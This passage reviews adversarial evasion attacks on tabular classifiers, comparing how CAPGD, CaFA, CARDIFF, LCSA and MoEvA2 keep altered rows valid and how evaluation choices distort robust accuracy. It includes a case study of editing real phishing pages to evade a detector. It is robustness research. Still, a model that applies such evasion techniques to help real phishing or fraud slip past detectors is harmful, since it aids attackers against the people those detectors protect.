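In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that ignores the constraints with one that repairs the row after each step. They used CAPGD for ten steps and let each standardised feature change by at most 0.1. On credit data, the repair overwrites the instalment with the value given by the loan formula. On two card-payment datasets, IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the repair sets the largest entry of each categorical feature to 1 and the others to 0.

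The measure of attack strength is PR-AUC, a score for how well the model ranks the rare positive cases above the rest. A valid flip is a changed prediction on a row that satisfies all the benchmark's rules. The counts are averages over three random seeds.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, rules ignored | PR-AUC, repair | Valid flips, rules ignored | Valid flips, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
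| Credit | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.0 | 17.0 |

On credit data, the repair increased the number of valid flips more than 500-fold without weakening the attack. About 27% of the flips were still invalid because the repair covers only the instalment. When Zeng and colleagues also held the immutable features fixed, every flip was valid, and the number of valid flips rose to 2,832.3. The total number of flips hardly changed. Holding these features fixed probably helped because the attack could no longer make them inconsistent with one another.

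(The published pseudocode does not check the budget again after the repair, so some of these loans may lie slightly outside it.)

On Sparkov, by contrast, the repair removed most of the attack's effect because the budget was too small to switch categories. The original category's entry can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and another can rise only from 0 to 0.1. The original category therefore always has the largest entry, and the repair restores it after every step. Three categorical features, including the US state, expand into most of the dataset's 75 columns, and the unrepaired attack gave them fractional values that no payment can have. A budget that permits a complete switch would be a fairer test.

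The repair guarantees only the rules it implements. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that rounds whole-number features and restores categories after the attack changes the row. AURORA does not enforce relations between features, so it would accept a loan with the wrong instalment.

### Keeping most of the adversarial values

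*CaFA* also applies a solver at the end, but it limits what the solver may change. Its attack, called CaFA as well, has three stages:

1. A database tool, FastADC, mines denial constraints from the training data. Each one names a combination of conditions that should not hold together for a pair of rows. The attack keeps the 5,000 highest-ranked rules.
2. TabPGD, a gradient attack that keeps feature types valid at each step, searches for a row that fools the model.
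3. If the row breaks a mined rule, the solver Z3 repairs it. The attack frees the least constrained features first and uses binary search to find the smallest number that allows a valid row, up to half of them. All the other features keep their adversarial values.

The nearest valid row that Gurobi finds could undo a little of the attack's change in every feature. Z3 may move the features it is allowed to change further, but it cannot alter the others, so more of the original attack remains.

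The main experiments attacked networks with five hidden layers on three datasets: phishing pages (10 features), bank marketing (11) and personal income (13). The table gives the percentage of rows that were both valid under the mined rules and misclassified:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| PGD + solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| C-PGD, penalty weight 0.1 | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
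| MoEvA2 | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| TabPGD | 19.3 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| TabPGD + solver (CaFA) | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |

The solver's repair made the attack less successful. On phishing data, TabPGD fooled the model on 99.8% of the rows before the repair and 78.5% after it. The success rate fell by 23 percentage points on bank data and 14 on income data. But the repair was still well worth it, because it raised the share of valid phishing rows from 19% to 88%.

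The row that the solver receives matters more than the solver. After plain PGD, Z3 could make only 6.5% of the phishing rows valid. PGD had a nominal budget of 100, which is practically no limit on normalised features. TabPGD could move an ordered feature by at most a thirtieth of its range. If half the features must keep extreme values, there is often no valid way to fill in the others.

C-PGD beat MoEvA2 on two of the three datasets, which is better than its reputation suggests. On the bank and income data, C-PGD caused the network to misclassify every row, but only 11% and 26% of its outputs, respectively, were valid. A penalty weight that is too small would produce this pattern. However, *CaFA* chose each attack's settings to maximise its joint success rate and gives results for only one weight. C-PGD also had the same huge budget as PGD, which makes it easy to cause misclassification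 but hard to keep outputs valid.

The mined rules also suit C-PGD poorly. Each requires that at least one of several conditions fail, so the penalty is a minimum over several branches, and repair has no single feature to overwrite.

CaFA has an optional stage that reruns TabPGD and freezes the least useful feature each time. On phishing data, this reduced the average number of changed features in successful rows from 5.5 to 2.1 and raised the joint rate before any solver was used from 19.3% to 47.4%. Changing fewer features disturbs fewer relations, even when the attack has no access to the rules. With the solver, however, the sparser version did worse, at 58.5% compared with 67.0%.

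### Valid under which rules?

In *CaFA*'s experiments, a row is valid if it satisfies rules that software inferred from data. These rules rejected 4.6% of the genuine rows in the phishing test set and 15.3% of those in the income test set. Such rules can also accept impossible rows. To measure this on bank data, *CaFA* took rows that satisfied the rules and broke one of four relations known to hold. The rules rejected 75.1% of the altered rows and accepted the rest.

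An older method, Valiant's algorithm, produced 51,000 rules for the same data, but they caught only 7.9%. Each rule lists one value per feature and requires the row to match at least one of them, so changing a single feature can repair a violation. These rules were easier for CaFA to satisfy. On phishing data, all its outputs satisfied them and 87.6% were also misclassified, compared with 67.1% for a tuned PGD attack followed by the same kind of projection. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier reported 60% for their own attacks under such rules and concluded that the rules make models more robust, but the newer figures contradict that conclusion.

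On bank data, 54.3% of PGD's outputs were valid and misclassified when the attack had no access to Valiant's rules, but only 26.9% were after projection onto those rules. This drop is puzzling because a solver need not change a row that is already valid. The two figures probably come from different PGD settings.

Success also depends on how strict the rules are. On bank data, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of rows with few mined rules, but on only about 30% with the rule set that best balanced the two kinds of error. A high success rate under exact enforcement can therefore mean that the rules are too permissive.

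The researchers tested this on 11 phishing pages from a public archive. They tried to edit each page and its address to match the output of each attack. For one page, this meant lengthening the address by one character, removing a digit and placing an unused "mailto" function in the code. The edited page looked the same and evaded the detector. At best, this worked for six of the 11 pages (about 55%).

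Enforcing the mined rules did not improve on the version of the attack that only minimised the number of changed features. The rules captured coarse relations, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the shares of different kinds of link, such as two shares never adding up to more than 100%. FastADC's search compared each feature only with the same feature in another row, so it could not directly produce a rule about a sum. Eleven pages are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but satisfying the mined rules exactly was clearly not enough to ensure that a page could exist.

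Dyrmishi and colleagues point out in their review that explicit enforcement gives strong guarantees only if the rules are sound and complete. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use CaFA on the same three datasets because it ensures valid inputs, but it does so only to the extent that its rules are sound and complete.

### Small average violations and valid rows

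*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* describes CARDIFF, an attack that alternates PGD steps with constraint steps. The constraint steps move rows towards the valid set without a solver. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from real rows, to move each row towards realistic data. Each constraint step also includes a correction along the gradient of the violation.

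The length of the correction balances staying close to the diffusion model's estimate of the clean row against reducing the violation, and a weight λ sets the importance of reducing the violation. The paper reports that λ close to zero works well in practice. The length then depends only on the distance to the estimate and the angle between the two directions, not on the size of the violation. CARDIFF therefore reduces violations without enforcing the rules exactly. It also needs smooth constraints, which excludes if-then rules unless the user approximates them.

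On credit data, the attacks compared as follows. The violation is the sum of the squared errors in six relations, averaged over the rows:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

By this measure, CAPGD comes last by a wide margin, although it was by far the stronger of the two penalty attacks when invalid rows counted as failures. Both results can hold because squaring makes the worst rows dominate the average, while a checker counts every invalid row equally, however small the violation. Suppose one attack returns 99 exactly valid rows and one that is off by 100 units. Its mean squared violation is 100. If another attack returns 100 rows that are each off by one unit, its mean is only 1, but none of its rows are valid.

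A mean of 1.8 therefore doesn't show how many of CARDIFF's rows would pass. A row with exactly this violation, all in one relation, would be off by about 1.4 units, far too much for a checker that requires an instalment to match to the cent. CAPGD's 157.8 is equally hard to interpret. Its repair should satisfy several of the credit equalities exactly, so either a few rows failed badly, the repair was inactive, or the violations are in relations the repair doesn't cover.

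The paper does not state whether robust accuracy counts invalid rows as failed attacks, but the PGD result suggests that it does not. PGD reduced accuracy to 46.6%. Credit models in the related experiments classified 66 to 70% of loans correctly before an attack, and plain PGD produced no valid loans in the 2022 experiments, so accuracy would probably have barely changed here if invalid rows had counted as failures. CARDIFF's rate of valid adversarial examples therefore remains unknown.

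### Guaranteed validity and learned dependencies

Another approach is to stay within the valid set throughout the attack. In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) propose TCGE, an algorithm that applies the largest change that breaks no constraint. It can be added to existing attacks and handles linear and non-linear relations, and they report that it guarantees valid adversarial examples. In tests across four domains, they found it more effective and faster than an attack designed for constrained tables.

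Shortening each step until the row is valid would not keep the attack working. If an attack raises only the amount of a loan, even a one-dollar change breaks the instalment formula, so the largest valid step has length zero. The attack has to change the dependent features as well. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee that the resulting row fools the model, because some models have no valid adversarial example within the budget.

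The blog post *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* describes a different kind of attack with the same limit. A trained generator produces the adversarial row in a single step, and a repair then guarantees that the row satisfies the rules. Like any repair applied at the end, it can undo the misclassification.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, build the dependencies into the search. Their attack, LCSA, learns from data which features depend on which others, using several neural networks. The change to feature j is

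δⱼ = νⱼ + (average predicted change in feature j, given the changes to the features it depends on)

where νⱼ is the part that the attack chooses. If the attack raises a loan amount, the predicted instalment rises with it. The gradient passes through this prediction, so it includes the effect of the instalment on the model's output. C-PGD's repair moves the instalment too, but leaves this effect out of the gradient.

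LCSA reports the first large successes of a gradient attack with a validity check on CTU-13, the botnet data. With an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under attack was:

| Architecture | CAPGD (%) | MoEvA2 (%) | LCSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.0 | 26.1 | 10.6 |
| VIME | 94.9 | 87.6 | 14.5 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 96.2 | 84.9 |

TabTransformer and STG stayed at 95.3% under all three attacks.

However, LCSA checks validity statistically. It keeps a row if the row is likely enough under the learned dependencies, and Zhou and colleagues count all other outputs as correctly classified. This check appears to accept rows that the 360 written rules would reject. When each feature could change by up to half its range, plain PGD reduced TabNet's accuracy on botnet data to 14.2%, although PGD had never produced a valid botnet row under the written rules.

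On synthetic data with known equations, LCSA came much closer to satisfying the equations than CAPGD did, with a mean deviation of 0.14 instead of 1.59 in one case, but its attack was slightly weaker. However, a network only estimates an instalment, and νⱼ can move the feature further from its exact value. Running LCSA's botnet outputs through the original constraint checker would show how many of its successes meet the validity standard applied to C-PGD and MoEvA2.

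## How invalid outputs make models look more robust than they are

Robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats invalid outputs. If the evaluator counts them as failed attacks, an attack that often violates the feature constraints makes the model look more robust than it is. If the evaluator skips the validity check, impossible rows that the model misclassifies count as successful attacks and lower its robust accuracy.

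### One set of outputs, three robust accuracies

The 2022 credit experiment in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* shows how much this choice matters. If the network classified all 4,000 loans correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy, in per cent, is:

| Attack | Invalid rows count as failures | Validity ignored | Invalid rows dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
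| PGD | 100.00 | 77.80 | No rows left |
| C-PGD | 90.15 | 77.97 | 84.03 |
| MoEvA2 | 2.52 | 0.10 | 2.52 |

Under the first rule, robust accuracy is 1 − V · q, where V is the share of outputs that are valid and q is the share of valid outputs that fool the model. For C-PGD, V is 61.68% and q is 15.97%. If a worse constraint handler halved V and left q unchanged, robust accuracy would rise from 90.15% to 95.07% without any change to the model. For PGD, V is zero, so the network appears perfectly robust.

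Ignoring validity lowers the C-PGD figure by 12 points to 77.97%, which is still far too high. C-PGD's failure to find an adversarial example is only weak evidence that the model is robust near a given row. Each valid example that MoEvA2 finds proves that the model fails near that row, so the network's true robust accuracy within this budget is at most 2.52%.

Malware data from the same paper is a better example of overstated vulnerability. MoEvA2 returns many candidates for each original row. Against a random forest, it found a misclassified candidate for every malicious program and a valid candidate for every program, but a candidate that was both for only 39.30%. Robust accuracy is therefore zero if the evaluator ignores validity and 60.70% otherwise. (The second figure is still only an upper limit, because MoEvA2 may have missed some valid adversarial examples.)

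### Judging defences with a weak attack

The 2022 paper also tested defences on the credit network. One was adversarial retraining, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The other added exclusive-or features computed from pairs of existing features. The table gives the success rate of each attack in per cent:

| Defence | C-PGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 97.48 |
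| Retraining on C-PGD examples | 8.78 | 94.90 |
| Retraining on MoEvA2 examples | 2.70 | 85.20 |
| Exclusive-or features | 0.00 | 80.43 |

The two networks were retrained on the same number of adversarial examples, made from the same original loans, so the difference between them comes from the examples themselves. The C-PGD examples helped mainly against short MoEvA2 searches, and their benefit shrank as the search ran for more generations.

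C-PGD ranks the four networks in the same order as MoEvA2, so a weak attack can still help compare defences. However, C-PGD greatly overstates how robust the networks are. After retraining on MoEvA2 examples, the network's robust accuracy is 97.3% under C-PGD and 14.8% under MoEvA2. With the exclusive-or features, the figures are 100% and 19.6%.

### What the exclusive-or features block

An exclusive-or feature, fₑ, is built from a pair of other features and must switch between 0 and 1 whenever one of them crosses its training average. The ten exclusive-or features added to the credit data probably cover all pairs of the five most important features that the attacker can change. The attacker knows the added features and their rules.

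The paper presents this as an effective defence, comparable to adversarial retraining. As evidence, it reports that MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations to reach 84% success against the defended networks, compared with 12 against the original. Combining the defences lowered MoEvA2's success rate to about 77% of the loans, compared with 82% after retraining alone with the same number of examples.

C-PGD's zero is weak evidence that the network improved. Suppose an attack raises a loan amount from just below its average to just above, so that fₑ should change from 0 to 1. The penalty is the absolute difference between fₑ and the exclusive-or. It has a slope with respect to fₑ but not the loan amount, because the exclusive-or is constant on each side of the average and jumps at it. The attack therefore can't use the gradient to find that lowering the amount by a few dollars would make the row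 valid again. Raising fₑ to 1 would also work, but that is a change of length 1, which exceeds the attack's budget of 0.2 on the credit data.

Researchers on image classifiers use the term gradient masking for a similar problem, in which adversarial examples still exist near the input but the model's gradients no longer lead an attack to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine recent defences relied on this effect, and broke six of them completely. With the exclusive-or features, the uninformative gradient comes from the penalty and not necessarily from the network, but it likewise fails to lead C-PGD to nearby adversarial examples.

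A standard check for masking is to add an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. Yadav and colleagues do this on image data with SPSA, which estimates a slope by comparing the loss at two nearby inputs. For one classifier of handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy at the largest budget was 59.37% under PGD but 8.04% under SPSA. On credit data, the gradient-free attack is MoEvA2. Its 80.43% success rate shows that most of the robustness suggested by C-PGD's 0% success rate was not real.

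*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes automatic checks on the attack. One detects runs that reach an adversarial example but return a different input that fails. This check would suit CAPGD, which can lose a valid adversarial example this way.

Masking is only part of the explanation, because the defence also lowered the success rate of MoEvA2, which uses no gradients, by 17 points. Against random forests, which have no gradients to mask, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 41.51% to 19.73% on credit data and from 31.89% to 20.99% on phishing data, but rose slightly on botnet data, from 5.41% to 6.63%. So the added features do make some models harder to attack, or at least make adversarial examples harder to find.

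The perturbation budget may account for part of this. Suppose the added features count towards the L2 distance. If one of the five important credit features crosses its average, the four added features that involve it all flip, giving a distance of √4 = 2, ten times the budget. On botnet data, where the defence probably pairs 19 features, one crossing flips 18 added features. The distance is then √18 ≈ 4.24, just over the budget of 4, which could explain why the defence stopped MoEvA2 completely there.

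Changes to the added features would not count against a real attacker, because the defender's software computes those features. A fairer test would measure distance over the original features only and let the attack recompute the added ones after each step. If C-PGD's success rate then returned to about 10%, that would mean the defence had blocked the attack without making the network more robust.

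### How current evaluations treat validity

Penalties are rarely used to enforce relations between features. In their 2025 review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 considered in some form whether the changed rows could exist. Only 28 dealt with relations between features, and 19 of these enforced them explicitly. Fourteen used projection and three used differentiable penalties, all three from the group that developed C-PGD.

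The review defines the attack success rate, the usual measure of success, as the share of generated examples that the model misclassifies. It treats validity as a separate criterion, so two studies can report the same success rate even if only one checked whether its examples were valid.

Current evaluations also differ in what they do with an invalid row:

| Evaluation | How it enforces validity | What it reports |
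|---|---|---|
| TabularBench | Written rules, checked after the attack | Robust accuracy, with invalid rows replaced by their originals |
| Tabular foundation models | The same rules, through CAPGD and CAA | Robust accuracy on the class the attacker wants to escape |
| AURORA | Valid categories and a distance threshold | A score from 0 to 100 that gives distant rows less weight |
| Kernel machines | CaFA's mined rules | Accuracy on the compliant rows only |

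In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues attack only correctly classified rows from the critical class, such as phishing addresses, and conclude that ignoring feature constraints overstates robustness. In AURORA, published in November 2026, Silva and colleagues conclude that conventional evaluations may overstate vulnerability. Both can be true, because an attack that ignores the constraints makes the model look too robust if the evaluator rejects the resulting invalid rows, and too vulnerable if the evaluator accepts them.

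AURORA's case study shows both effects. The model is a set of decision trees that detects network intrusions from four features. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of its predictions, but the rows it produced were so far from the originals that the adjustment reduced this rate to 0.12%. The model scored 83 out of 100 against the original image attacks, with a worst case of 73, but 65 against attacks adapted to tables, with a worst case of 13.

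However, the second set of attacks also included A2PM, a method designed for tables that has no counterpart in the first set. Without A2PM, the published formula and results give an average score of about 82, almost the same as for the image attacks. The gap between 65 and 83 therefore comes mostly from adding a stronger attack, not from enforcing validity.

AURORA's adjustment is also lenient. It adds its penalty for invalid categories only when a row is beyond the distance threshold, so an invalid row close to the original keeps its full weight. The relative loss of accuracy, one of the score's three components, isn't adjusted. With the image attacks, this component accounts for nearly all of the points the model lost.

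Yadav and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, drop the rows that break CaFA's rules, which can make an attack appear to improve the model. On bank data, a neural network's accuracy was 87.8% before the attack and 90.3% after the attack's gradient stage, probably because the second figure covers only the compliant rows, which the network happened to classify better. Readers cannot calculate the attack's success rate without the number of remaining rows. The tabular experiments also lack the SPSA check used in the image experiments.

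A single robust accuracy figure can mislead even when the evaluator counts invalid rows consistently. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests two models trained on many synthetic tables, which classify new rows using labelled examples. The table gives their percentage accuracy on phishing addresses. In the last column, the attacker reuses addresses that CAA made to fool RLN, a different model.

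| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA | Addresses made against RLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 | 63.0 |
| TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 | 17.5 |

Under CAPGD alone, TabICL looks much more robust than TabPFNv2, but CAA, which adds MoEvA2's search, reverses the order. Attacks made without any access to TabICL were even more effective against it than CAA, so CAPGD must have missed many adversarial examples. The success of attacks without model access over one that uses the model's gradients suggests gradient masking. However, CAPGD may also have returned mostly invalid rows, and robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. CAA can also overstate robustness if its search is too short. On phishing data, extending the search from 50 to 200 generations cut both models' accuracy by more than half.

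A model can also score well on robustness by flagging too many legitimate inputs. In TabularBench, adversarial training increased TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing data from 11.0% to 91.8%. But the retrained model's accuracy on all addresses was only 70.0%, although it caught 99.4% of the phishing ones. Since half the addresses are legitimate, it must have flagged about 59% of those as phishing. An attacker has little chance of evading a model that flags so many addresses. Simonetto and colleagues report these other measures in an appendix, where readers can find the problem.

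### What a robustness report should include

To let readers tell a robust model from a failed attack, a report should give:

- The number of attacked rows, how the authors chose them, and the model's accuracy and false-alarm rate before the attack.
- Four counts that add up to the number of attacked rows: valid and misclassified, valid and correctly classified, invalid and misclassified, invalid and correctly classified. With these, readers can apply any of the counting rules themselves.
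- The rules, the tolerance of the checker, and the features that count towards the distance.
- How often the outputs satisfied each rule, since one difficult rule can invalidate every row.
- How far the valid but unsuccessful rows moved, which exposes an attack that barely changes them.
- The number of runs that passed through a valid adversarial example but returned something else.
- The results of at least one strong attack that uses no gradients, under the same rules and budget, and the share of rows on which any of the attacks succeeded.
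- Success rates for longer runs and larger budgets. If they are still rising at the largest setting, the reported robust accuracy is probably too high.
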